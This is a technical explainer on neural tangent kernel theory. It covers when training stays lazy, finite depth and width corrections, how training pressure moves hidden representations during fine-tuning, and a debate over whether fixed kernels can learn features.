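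How large α must be depends heavily on the eigenvalues. For the squared loss and zero initial output, the condition on α simplifies to

κ · (λ_max/λ_min)^(3/2) < 1/32

where κ includes the multiplier and uses the Jacobian's fastest rate of change. With a single output the two eigenvalues are equal. The two-weight network that starts at 10 meets the condition, and the one that starts at 1, with its initial output subtracted, does not. If the largest eigenvalue is 10,000 times the smallest, κ must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Training can of course be lazy without meeting the condition, but a small κ is no guarantee when the kernel has some very small eigenvalues and training continues until it has fitted every component.

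A model with too few weights to fit all the targets can also train lazily. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for large α, such a model converges exponentially fast to a local minimum near its starting point. Lazy training will not reach weights further away, even if they are much better.

### Cross-entropy and finite steps

Cross-entropy is not strongly convex, and it has no minimum when labels give the correct class a probability of 1, as they ordinarily do. *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Seleznova, 2024) explains that the loss tends to zero only as the weights go to infinity, so the network must eventually leave any neighbourhood where its linearised model is accurate. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that the empirical kernel does not converge to a fixed kernel under this loss.

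Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to keep the training of classifiers close to its linearisation. One is to add a penalty (β/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss. Gradient flow never raises the total loss above its initial value L₀, so the weights stay within √(2L₀/β) of their starting point, however long training lasts. The other is to give every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does. With two classes and a target of 0.9 for the correct one, the optimal difference between the outputs is ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. In both cases they proved that the gap between a network of width m and its linearised model is at most of order (log m)^c/√m at every input and for all time, where c depends on the architecture.

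Earlier work showed that the kernel changes if one counts the softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities, as the network's last layer. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating the softmax as part of the loss and linearising only the outputs that go into it. Their guarantee is for training with a penalty that pulls the weights towards their initial values, so it doesn't directly cover ordinary weight decay, which pulls them towards zero.

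Finite steps can also end lazy training. In the experiments of *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), networks of widths 128 to 512 stayed near their initial weights with a step size of 0.001. A network of width 1,024 did not, and its kernel collapsed, although it reached a similar final loss. Halving the step size made training lazy again. If the step size stays fixed while width increases, the kernel's largest eigenvalue can grow until the steps are too large for gradient flow to approximate training well. Widening a network can then make its training less lazy, contrary to what the infinite-width theorem might suggest.

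### What lazy training costs

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training is desirable, first on a problem with a known answer. A "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU units labelled random points on a sphere, and a larger "student" network of the same kind learned from those labels. They made the student's training lazier by increasing the variance of its initial weights.

The experiment was in two dimensions, with 15 examples and 20 student units, so each unit's path could be plotted. The student's units moved until they pointed in the same directions as the teacher's when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when the initial weights were large. Both students reached almost zero training loss, but only the one with small initial weights learned the teacher's features.

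In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 student units, the test loss rose with the initial variance, then levelled off at exactly the loss of the linearised model. The best test loss reached at any point during training also rose, so overfitting from training too long was not the only reason lazy training did badly. As the number of student units m increased, students with α(m) = 1/√m became lazier and generalised poorly, while with α(m) = 1/m the test loss stayed fairly close to zero.

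In 2019 they added experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, with its initial output subtracted and the difference multiplied by a factor α, which they varied from 1 to 10⁷. To check how lazy the training was, they measured the share of ReLU units that were on for the same inputs before and after training. As α rose, this share approached 100 per cent, while test accuracy fell sharply and then levelled off.

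Since wider networks usually perform better, they also tried VGG-11 with eight times as many channels and ResNet-18, a residual network, with seven times as many. For the linearised versions they set α to 10⁷. They compared these networks with two published methods that train a linear classifier on features obtained without training a network.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
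| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Features designed in advance | not given | 82.3% |

The linearised networks got about 40 per cent of the training images wrong, even though they had far more weights than training examples and should have been able to fit the data. The gap of 28 points for VGG-11 therefore does not measure the value of learning features. Fixed features cannot be the whole explanation either, because random features are also fixed and reached 84.2 per cent.

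Chizat and colleagues name ill-conditioning as a cause. They computed the kernel matrix of VGG-11 on 500 images, which has 5,000 eigenvalues because the network has ten outputs. The largest ten were about ten times the size of the next ones, and the rest fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. The thousandth eigenvalue is therefore around a thousandth of the leading ones, so gradient descent needs about a thousand times as many steps to fit that component. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the problem comes from the architecture rather than the photographs.

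They also cite a linearised convolutional network whose architecture avoids the ill-conditioning. It reached 77.4 per cent without the usual altered copies of images in its training set, which is still well below a standard network but closes much of the original gap. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show that these well-performing networks were not training lazily, but they are a poor measure of how much accuracy a fixed kernel loses once training has fitted the data. The teacher–student experiments are better evidence of that loss, because the lazy student fitted its training data and still generalised worse.

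### Why deep networks are harder to linearise

The infinite-width theorem fixes the depth and lets the width grow. Real networks have finite depth and width, and the ratio of depth to width matters. A ReLU layer with m units and random weights multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor. The mean square of this factor is 1 + 5/m times its squared mean. This ratio is close to 1 for a single wide layer, but over d layers it compounds to (1 + 5/m)^d, or about exp(5d/m).

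Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel inherits this growth. For a fully connected ReLU network with initial weights of variance 2/m,

E[Θ₀(x, x)²] / E[Θ₀(x, x)]² ≃ exp(5d/m)

E[change in Θ(x, x)] / E[Θ₀(x, x)] ≃ (d²/(m·m₀)) · exp(5d/m)

The averages are over the random initial weights, m₀ is the number of inputs, and ≃ means equal up to constant factors. The second line gives the change, per unit of learning rate, after one step on x with the squared loss. At fixed depth, both lines agree with the infinite-width theorem. If depth and width grow together, the kernel stays random, and it can also keep changing if the number of inputs grows in proportion.

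When hidden layers differ in width, the sum of 1/width over those layers replaces d/m. A single narrow layer can therefore make up most of the sum. For example, nine layers of 1,000 units and one layer of 10 units give a sum of 0.109, of which the narrow layer contributes 0.1.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) replaced these estimates with exact formulas for the limit in which depth and width grow in proportion. When the input dimension is small compared with the width, their formula gives the following values for the same kind of network.

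| Depth divided by width | E[Θ₀²]/E[Θ₀]² | Standard deviation of the kernel, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 240% |
| 1 | 56 | 740% |

Experiments that drew 500 sets of initial weights for each of many networks of widths 100, 200 and 500 matched the theory well. So even a network ten times as wide as it is deep can start with a kernel far from the infinite-width value.

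Averaging over many networks hides how far Θ₀(x, x) can be from its mean in a single network, which is what one actually trains. Hanin and Nica's formula for the mean does not contain the width, and *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* confirms that the mean needs no finite-width correction for ReLU, although it does for GeLU, a smooth alternative.

The variance of the initial weights, written v/m, matters as much as the ratio. ReLU discards half of a signal's squared length on average, so each layer multiplies the squared length by v/2. At v = 2, called the edge of chaos, signals and gradients keep their typical size. Larger values of v put the network in the chaotic phase, where a hundred layers at v = 2.2 multiply the squared length by about 14,000. Smaller values put it in the ordered phase, where a hundred layers at v = 1.8 shrink the squared length to 0.00003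 of its initial value.

Seleznova and Kutyniok found that when depth and width grow together in the chaotic phase, the randomness of the kernel grows exponentially with d/m, and one gradient step with a fixed learning rate changes the kernel by an unbounded factor. At the edge of chaos, the randomness also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The randomness and the change after one step both vanish only in the ordered phase.

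A multiplier α can still make training lazy in the chaotic phase, but it must grow exponentially with depth, as (v/2)^(d/2). The multiplier reduces the relative change in the kernel by a factor of α², but it doesn't reduce the kernel's relative randomness, because it scales the kernel's mean and fluctuations equally. Such a network would follow its own linearised model closely, but the infinite-width kernel would still predict its behaviour badly.

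The ordered phase is stable, but it limits what a deep network can learn. The weights' contribution to the kernel shrinks towards zero with depth, leaving only the biases' contribution. Most of that comes from the last few layers, where different inputs have almost the same representation. In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) took the width to infinity first and then increased the depth. They found that in both the ordered and chaotic phases, the infinite-width kernel approaches the same constant for every pair of inputs, exponentially fast. A matrix with identical entries has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so training with this limiting kernel can only shift all the outputs together.

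At the edge of chaos the decline is much slower, roughly as log(d)/d. There the kernel divided by depth approaches one value for an input paired with itself and a single lower value for any two different inputs of the same length. Such a kernel can memorise the training set, but it gives every new input the same prediction, because each new input is equally similar to every training example.

Hayou and colleagues compared this infinite-width solution with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on images of handwritten digits. The table gives test accuracy for fully connected ReLU networks. "Fails" means an accuracy of about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

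| Depth | Kernel, edge of chaos | Kernel, ordered phase | SGD, edge of chaos | SGD, ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.64% | 96.57% | 97.05% | 97.11% |
| 30 | 96.95% | fails | 97.55% | fails |
| 300 | fails | fails | 98.14% | fails |

The kernel solution used only 10,000 images, so the small differences at depths 3 and 30 may mean little. The result at depth 300 is much stronger evidence, because the network learned to classify 98 per cent of the digits correctly while the kernel learned nothing, so the network cannot have been following that kernel. It could still have stayed close to its own linearised model, but Hanin and Nica's result makes that unlikely unless its layers were much wider than 300 units.

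Residual connections slow the kernel's decline whatever the initial variance, but they also make its size grow exponentially with depth. The kernel solution for a plain residual network failed at depth 30. Dividing the contribution of block l by √l restored its accuracy to about 97 per cent. At depth 300 the kernel solution failed even with this scaling, while SGD reached about 98 per cent with or without it.

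These results concern the start of training, or a single step on a single example. Seleznova and Kutyniok also trained networks with 20 layers of 300 units on the digits and found that the kernel changed noticeably over the full run, even in the ordered phase. Hanin and Nica conjecture that when depth and width are both large and their ratio is small but not zero, a network is stable enough to train and its kernel still adapts somewhat to the data. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) questions whether "lazy" is the right word for this regime. It analyses how features evolve there when depth is tied to width and training stops early.

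## How does linearisation describe the pressure of training on hidden representations?

The output equation does not require the kernel to stay constant, so it holds even where the infinite-width kernel fails. The same derivation gives the velocity of a hidden representation at any moment of training if we stop the chain rule at the hidden layer instead of the output. We call this velocity the instantaneous pressure on the representation.

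### The equation for a hidden layer

Choose a hidden layer and write h(x) for the vector of its activations. Let u hold the weights on which h depends, which are those of the layer itself and of all the layers below it. In most networks the loss depends on u only through the hidden representations of the training inputs, so under gradient flow

du/dt = −Σᵢ Jₕ(xᵢ)ᵀ g(xᵢ), with g(xᵢ) = ∂L/∂h(xᵢ)

Jₕ(x) is the Jacobian of h(x) with respect to u. The vector g(xᵢ) is the backpropagated error, which holds the slope of the loss along each hidden activation. Multiplying both sides by Jₕ(x) gives

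dh(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) g(xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = Jₕ(x)Jₕ(x′)ᵀ

K is the hidden-state kernel. For a layer of m units, K(x, x′) is an m × m matrix. Under gradient flow, the equation is exact for inputs inside or outside the training set.

The backpropagated error is itself a product:

g(xᵢ) = (∂f/∂h(xᵢ))ᵀ ∂L/∂f(xᵢ)

*How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the equation for classifiers and names its parts. It calls the error at the output, ∂L/∂f, the "energy". With cross-entropy, this is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label, so it shrinks as the predictions improve. The "direction", ∂f/∂h, depends on the weights above the layer and determines which change in the hidden representation would correct the output. The kernel depends on the weights below and determines how much a correction at xᵢ carries over to x.

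The three-weight network from the first section illustrates all three. Its hidden unit is h(x) = b·x and its output is ah(x), with a = 1 and b = (1, 1). Training on x₁ = (1, 0) gives an output error of −1. Since a = 1, the backpropagated error is also −1. The only weights below the hidden unit are the two components of b, so K(x₂, x₁) = x₂·x₁ = 0.6. Linearisation therefore predicts that a step of size 0.1 raises the hidden value at x₂ by −0.1 × 0.6 × (−1) = 0.06, from 1.4 to 1.46. This prediction is exact because the hidden value is linear in b.

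### How the output kernel splits by layer

The same split works in a network of any depth. The derivative of the output with respect to one entry of a weight matrix is the activation coming into that weight times the output's derivative with respect to the sum it feeds. For a fully connected network with one output, leaving out biases and constant factors, the kernel is therefore

Θₜ(x, x′) = Σₗ [α⁽ˡ⁾(x)·α⁽ˡ⁾(x′)] × [γ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x)·γ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x′)]

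where α⁽ˡ⁾ holds the activations of layer l and γ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the preactivations of the next layer. The first bracket is a forward-activation kernel and the second a backward-gradient kernel. In the three-weight example, the two terms are the contributions of 0.6 from b and 1.4 from a.

Two inputs influence each other through a layer's weights only if the forward kernel, which compares their activations, and the backward kernel, which compares how the layers above use those activations, are both nonzero. Even if the activations are nearly identical, training on one input changes the output for the other very little through that layer's weights when the layers above use them in unrelated ways. In *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2021) point out that in a deep random network the forward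 kernel distinguishes inputs less well as more layers lie below it, and the backward kernel does so less well as more layers lie above it. They propose that the weights of some middle layer usually come to match the labels best during training because neither kernel has lost too much information about the inputs' differences there.

The backward gradients also shape the weights. Each training step adds to a layer's weight matrix a sum of products of backpropagated errors and incoming activations, so the matrix grows mainly along the directions of the errors. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured this in a network whose target depended on only five of its inputs. They compared WᵀW with WᵀCW, where W is the first layer's weight matrix and C is the covariance of the backward gradients at that layer. After training, the correlation between the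 two matrices was 0.93. It fell to 0.53 when they gave C random eigenvectors but kept its eigenvalues, so the weights had aligned with the particular directions of the gradients. In image classifiers and a small language model, the changes in the weights were strongly aligned with the gradients from early in training.

### The pressure on a readout

A linear readout is a fixed direction v in the hidden layer, and v·h(x) is its value at input x. Researchers often fit such a direction to a property of interest, such as whether a sentence is formal. Its velocity is

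d(v·h(x))/dt = −Σᵢ vᵀK(x, xᵢ) g(xᵢ)

The property itself appears nowhere in this formula. A loss about something else can move the readout in two ways.

The simpler way is through the direction term. If the output depends on v at all, correcting the output will usually push hidden representations along v. A sentiment classifier that depends slightly on formality will change its representation of formality when trained on sentiment labels, and the kernel will extend the change to sentences outside the training set.

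The other way doesn't require the output to use v. Suppose a single unit s(x) = b·x feeds two hidden units through weights c₁ = c₂ = 1, and the output reads only the first. The readout is the second. The kernel is then

K(x, x′) = s(x)s(x′)I + (x·x′)ccᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from c, and it moves each unit according to its own error. The second comes from b, which the units share, so it mixes their errors. With b, x₁ and x₂ as before, an error of −1 at x₁ moves the first unit at x₂ with velocity 2 and the second with velocity 0.6. The second unit has no effect on the loss, yet it moves on an input that was not in the training set.

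The readout doesn't change when every error is zero, which happens once the network fits its training data. It also doesn't change when the output doesn't respond to the layer. For example, if the final layer starts at zero, its weights must change before any error can propagate back to the hidden units. When errors do propagate back, the readout can still stay the same because their effects cancel across examples or add up to a movement perpendicular to v.

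The kernel can also be zero. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) uses the equation to rederive a case that Kumar and colleagues found in 2022. If h(x) = Bx for a matrix B, the kernel is (x·x′)I, so an input perpendicular to every training input keeps the same hidden representation throughout training, however much the other representations change. Adding a trainable bias to h changes the kernel to (x·x′ + 1)I, and the perpendicular input's representation then changes too.

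### Token positions and tied embeddings

Language models are usually transformers, which compute a hidden representation for each token position in a text and use the same weights at every position. The sum therefore runs over positions as well as texts. For position p of text x,

dhₚ(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Σ_q K_pq(x, xᵢ) g_q(xᵢ)

Attention also allows the prediction at one position to use hidden representations at earlier positions. The backpropagated error g_q therefore sums contributions from the loss at position q and the losses at all later positions. As a result, training can push a representation to hold information that does not help predict the next token but helps predict later ones.

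Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much these later losses matter by using "myopic" training, in which the loss at one position sends no gradient to the hidden states of earlier positions. They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position receives a random number. With probability p the target is a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is the current number. A two-layer transformer does best if it computes each number's sine immediately and stores it for later.

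| Loss divided by p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Always answering zero scores 1.26 on this scale, so the myopically trained model learned little or nothing. The ordinary model did store the sines, even when it had to output a sum at only one position in a hundred. On natural text, the later losses mattered much less for small models such as GPT-2, where the features that help predict the next token mostly seem to be useful later anyway. The effect of the later losses grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model.

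The equation needs an extra term if the model ties its embeddings. A language model has an input matrix E that turns each token into a vector, and an output matrix that turns the last hidden representation into a score for each token. Tying means using E for both. E then lies below the hidden layer and also above it, so the loss depends on E by a route that bypasses h:

dhₚ(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Σ_q K_pq(x, xᵢ) g_q(xᵢ) − (∂hₚ(x)/∂E)(∂L/∂E)_out

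The last factor is the gradient from E's role as the output matrix. The model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so this gradient generally moves the vector of every token, including tokens absent from the training batch. This changes the hidden representation of any text containing such a token. Without tying, the input vector of an absent token receives no gradient.

The extra term can be large. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the output route supplied most of the gradient to E early in the training of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The model's shared matrix was more similar to the output matrix of an untied version than to its input matrix, with average cosine similarities of 0.719 and 0.525 after the best linear map was fitted to each pair. The two versions also differed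 in their training data, but scaling up the gradient from the input route reduced the bias towards the output matrix, which supports the explanation that the output gradient causes it. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), many small and medium models still tie the two matrices, including Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, while DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B keep them separate.

### Predicting how far features move

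Fine-tuning is a good test of the hidden-layer equation because the representations are already useful when it begins. A common method is to replace a pretrained network's last layer with a randomly initialised one, called the head, and train the whole network on a new task. Kumar and colleagues argued that a random head sends misleading errors into the pretrained layers and distorts their features. They proposed training the head alone until it converges, called linear probing, before training the whole network.

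Ren and colleagues used the equation to predict how this first stage affects the second. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) later included the result in what he calls "force analysis". In this analysis, the prediction error supplies a force, and the other factors modify it before it reaches the object being studied, here a hidden representation.

Write y for the label as a vector of probabilities and p₀ for the model's prediction when fine-tuning begins. Adding up the equation over T steps and bounding each factor separately gives

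average ‖h_T − h₀‖ ≤ c × average ‖y − p₀‖

The average on the right is the initial energy. A new head that assigns equal probability to ten classes has an energy of about 0.95, and one that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 has an energy of about 0.01. The constant c is T times the step size times the largest sizes of the kernel and the head. The proof assumes a fixed kernel, a linear head, and prediction errors that only shrink. Ren and colleagues call the bound loose, and it gets looser as training continues, because c grows with T even after the features have stopped moving.

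For a network with two linear layers, they went beyond a bound and estimated where the features end up. With a single training example, the average dot product between the old and new features is proportional to

‖B₀‖² + q₀(y − q₀)/κ

where q₀ is now the output after head training, y the target, B₀ the matrix that produces the initial features, and κ the output kernel, which they hold fixed. The dot product is largest when q₀ = y/2, so a half-trained head leaves the features longer along their original direction than a finished head or an untrained one would. The distance that the features move, on the other hand, keeps growing as q₀ falls from y to 0. A little energy therefore mostly stretches the features, while a lot of energy turns them.

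To see how much the turning matters, Ren and colleagues pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on distorted images of three of them. They did this seven times with different amounts of head training, then combined every head with every set of pretrained layers to make 49 networks. Layers that had started with a barely trained head worked badly with heads from other runs, while those that had started with a better-trained head were largely interchangeable. A readout direction fitted before fine-tuning may also no longer measure the same property afterwards, but the equation gives the movement along v correctly whether or not it does.

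They then looked for the best amount of head training on real tasks. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning for four of their ten combinations of pretraining and new task.

| Pretraining and new task | No head training | 200 epochs | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs without labels, then flowers | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, then flowers | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
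| ImageNet with labels, then STL10 photographs | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Molecules, then toxicity | 81.3% | 79.7% | 83.3% |

Stopping early beat both extremes in all ten combinations, by 0.07 to 3 percentage points over the better one. Some advantage was almost guaranteed, because the number of epochs was chosen on validation data from a range that included both extremes. The second row is more informative. Features learned from CIFAR-10 suited flowers poorly, and training the head for 200 epochs made the final result much worse than not training it first. Linear probing evidently helps only when the pretrained features suit the new task.

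Ren and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the energy while keeping the head training time fixed. They trained the head on softened labels, which put a weight of 0.9 on the true class and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over all ten classes, and then fine-tuned with ordinary labels. Because the two kinds of label differ, some energy is left for fine-tuning even if the head fits the softened labels perfectly. The distances below are squared, and the accuracy is for the network pretrained with labels.

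| Labels for the head | Labels for fine-tuning | Distance, pretrained with labels | Distance, pretrained without labels | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 6.7 | 1.79 | 97.6% |
| Softened | Ordinary | 9.3 | 1.84 | 97.9% |
| Softened | Softened | 7.4 | 1.73 | 97.7% |
| Ordinary | Softened | 13.9 | 3.04 | 97.0% |

The reserved energy moved the features further in the network pretrained with labels, and using softened labels in both stages removed most of the effect. In the other network, the distance barely changed, but the angle between the old and new features grew. In the last row, training has already made the head's predictions nearly certain, so fine-tuning pushes its confidence down instead of up. If both heads had converged, the second and fourth rows would start with about the same energy, yet in the fourth row the features moved much further and accuracy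 fell. The size of the initial error is therefore not enough to predict how far the features move.

Ren and colleagues also checked their assumption about the kernel, using 2,500 pairs of inputs. The hidden-state kernel changed much more slowly when fine-tuning started from pretrained layers than when it started from random ones. They measured only the kernel's overall size and the size of its changes from step to step. Ren acknowledges that tracking size alone is a weakness in much of his analysis, because the kernel is a matrix and can change the force's direction as well as its size. He is also less certain that the analysis is useful when the features change substantially.

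### A second test, on a language model

Tomihari and Sato applied the equation to RoBERTa-base, a text transformer, with 13 classification datasets. Their analysis adds the size of the head to the energy and direction terms. Multiplying the head by s, with the errors unchanged, also multiplies the pressure on the hidden representations by s. Each movement of the representations then changes the output s times as much, so their movement changes the output s² times as fast. The representations therefore need to move only 1/s as far to produce a given change in the output.

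A larger head puts more pressure on the hidden representations at first, but for less time, because it corrects the errors sooner. The energy bound, in which a larger head raises c, seems to contradict this result because it covers a fixed number of steps and doesn't account for the earlier correction.

Linear probing raised the head's norm from 0.95 to 24.8 on the CB dataset and from 0.78 to 31.0 on RTE, while ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it. On CB, the part of the output kernel that passes through the hidden representations was about 520 times as large after probing. The head's norm grew by a factor of about 26, whose square is about 680, so the quadratic rule is roughly right. This part of the kernel accounted for about 20 per cent of the predicted change in the outputs before probing and practically all of it afterwards.

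The hidden representations nevertheless moved less after probing, as predicted. With LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves, the distance on RTE was 10.6 without probing and 4.6 with it. The distance therefore fell by a factor of 2.3 with a head 40 times as large, so the 1/s rule correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, at least in this comparison. Probing also reduces the initial errors, and practitioners usually fine-tune with a smaller learning rate after it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the head's norm. Tomihari and Sato isolated this effect in another experiment by rescaling the head before fine-tuning, and found that larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

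Their formula for the change in features treats fine-tuning as one pass through the data with a fixed kernel and fixed errors. They list this as a limitation, because actual fine-tuning takes many steps, and both the errors and the head change along the way.

### Pressure is a velocity

The pressure on a representation at one moment need not point toward its final state. Four small cases, all using the squared loss and gradient flow, show how large the mismatch can be.

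In the first, the hidden value is h(x) = b·x, the head is fixed at 1, and b starts at zero. There are two training inputs, (2, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target −1. We watch the hidden value at a third input, (1, 2), whose kernel value with each of them is 2. At the start of training, the two errors are equal and opposite, so their pressures on this hidden value cancel. But the network learns the first input's target four times as fast, so the first error shrinks sooner and the net pressure becomes negative.

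The other three cases use the two-weight network with output ab, hidden value b and target 1. The pressure on b is a(1 − ab). In the first case, the head a starts with the wrong sign, at −0.5, and b starts at 1. In the second, both weights start at 0.1. In the third, both start at 10 and we subtract the initial output of 100, as in the previous section.

| Case | Hidden value at start | Initial pressure | Hidden value at end | End according to the linearised model |
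|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing errors | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Head with the wrong sign | 1 | −0.75 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Small weights | 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| Large weights | 10 | 10 | 10.05 | 10.05 |

When the head weight a starts with the wrong sign, training pushes the hidden value down until a reaches zero, at which point the hidden value is 0.87. Once a turns positive, training pushes the hidden value back up, past its starting point. A randomly initialised head can have the same effect on pretrained features. Ren and colleagues found that the direction term changed a great deal at the start of fine-tuning if they had not trained the head first, but very little if they had trained it for 1,024 epochs.

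With small weights, the pressure grows at first, because a larger a makes b grow faster and a larger b makes a grow faster. It nearly quadruples, to 0.385, before the shrinking error brings it back to zero. The linearised model misses this growth because it keeps the output's sensitivity to the hidden value at its low initial level. It therefore moves the hidden value five times too far.

The last row has the largest initial pressure but the smallest movement, because a tiny change in the hidden value is enough to correct the output. The linearised model is accurate in this row and in the first, where the initial pressure did not predict the movement. A frozen kernel can therefore predict where a representation ends up if we follow the changing errors to the end of training. Once the kernel or the direction term changes substantially, following the errors is no longer enough to predict the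 final representation.

Deep networks have the same feedback between layers. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) derived equations for very wide networks scaled so that their features change during training. Each hidden activation is a random initial part plus a sum of past errors, weighted by forward kernels and backward gradients. The backward gradients follow a corresponding equation that contains the activations. Predicting a hidden representation at a later time therefore requires the forward and backward kernels between every pair of earlier times. A single parameter multiplies the sum of past errors, and as it goes to zero, the feedback disappears and the kernel becomes fixed.

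## Why do hidden representations barely move in very wide networks, and when do they move?

A very wide network can fit its training targets while every hidden unit's activation stays almost where it started, even though the output is just a weighted sum of those activations. To see how, take the wide network from the first section, now with N units and a nonlinear function φ:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x)

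The initial weights are again independent standard normal draws. For an input of length 1, each unit and the output then have a typical size of about 1.

### Many small moves that add up

Let e be the error at a training input x of length 1. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the weighted sum wⱼ·x by

−ηe · aⱼφ′(wⱼ·x)/√N

The error picks up the factor 1/√N as it passes back through the output layer. With N = 10,000, each unit moves by about 0.01, or 1 per cent of its typical size.

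On the way forward, the output layer multiplies this move by aⱼφ′(wⱼ·x)/√N once more. Unit j therefore changes the output by about

−ηe · aⱼ²φ′(wⱼ·x)²/N

Since aⱼ is now squared, all N contributions have the same sign, so ten thousand changes of about 0.0001 add up to about 1. If the units moved equally far in random directions, most of the contributions would cancel, and the output would change by only about 0.01.

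If φ is the identity, the input is the number 1, and the output has to rise by 1, we can calculate the final weights directly. When we train only the incoming weights, unit j's weight goes from wⱼ to wⱼ + 0.01aⱼ. When we also train the output weights, they supply half of the rise, so unit j's incoming weight ends at about wⱼ + 0.005aⱼ.

### Some readouts still change

The vector of all N activations has a length of about √N, which is 100 here. If each activation changes by about 1/√N, the vector moves a distance of about 1, whatever the width. That is tiny compared with the vector's length, but the output of a unit-length readout changes by the same amount if the readout points in the direction of the move.

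In the linear example, the right direction is that of a, the vector of output weights. If we train only the incoming weights, the readout along a/‖a‖ changes by 1, which is large because its initial value also has a typical size of 1. This is expected, since ‖a‖ is close to √N, making this readout almost identical to the output. With ReLU, the movement is only partly aligned with a because inactive units don't move, but the readout still changes by order 1.

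Training changes the value of a unit-length readout by only about 0.01 if the readout is chosen without reference to the output weights. The same is true of a readout fitted to tell two inputs apart in the untrained network. The activations for those two inputs can differ by about 100 along the readout's direction, and training moves each by about 0.01.

### A debate about features and transfer

The Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (GP stands for Gaussian process) uses this scaling to argue that fixed kernels cannot explain feature learning. If no unit changes during training, a unit that detects cars would already have to exist in the random network. The post also argues that such a network cannot use what it learned on one task to learn another from less data (transfer learning).

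John Wentworth objected in the comments that the argument covered only one gradient step. The author replied that Jacot and colleagues had proved the result for any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted this. (The post itself says that each unit needs to change by only 1/N. That is the size of its contribution to the output, while its activation changes by about 1/√N.)

Wentworth's better objection was that researchers often study linear combinations of activations instead of single units, and that most combinations should change. The author eventually agreed that some do, such as the one along the direction of the output's derivatives, which in the linear case is the direction of the output weights. But most combinations do not change noticeably, because with n training examples the main change at any one input lies in at most n of the N directions, and a typical combination has little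 overlap with those directions.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most across inputs. In the infinite-width limit, it would not pick out the changes, contrary to another of Wentworth's expectations. Its results depend only on the inner products between activation vectors, which are the entries of the forward kernel. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that this kernel, divided by N, keeps its initial value in the limit.

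Wentworth correctly argued that a first task still changes the starting point for the second, which can affect both the speed of learning and the final solution. The author then revised the claim to say that a fixed kernel allows only the weakest kind of transfer. The wide ReLU network from the second section, whose kernel is 1 for each input with itself and 0.55 between x₁ and x₂, shows how weak this transfer is. Suppose the network's output starts at zero, and training on a first task brings it to 1 at both inputs. A second task then provides a target for x₁ only.

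| Second task | Correct output at x₂ | Prediction without the first task | Prediction after the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| First task with its sign reversed | −1 | −0.55 | −0.10 |

Training on the first task removes the error of 0.45 on the second if the two tasks are identical, but doubles it if the sign is reversed. A network that had learned a useful feature could handle the reversal by changing the sign of one output weight. With a fixed kernel, training on the first task helps only if the two tasks have similar outputs as well as similar features.

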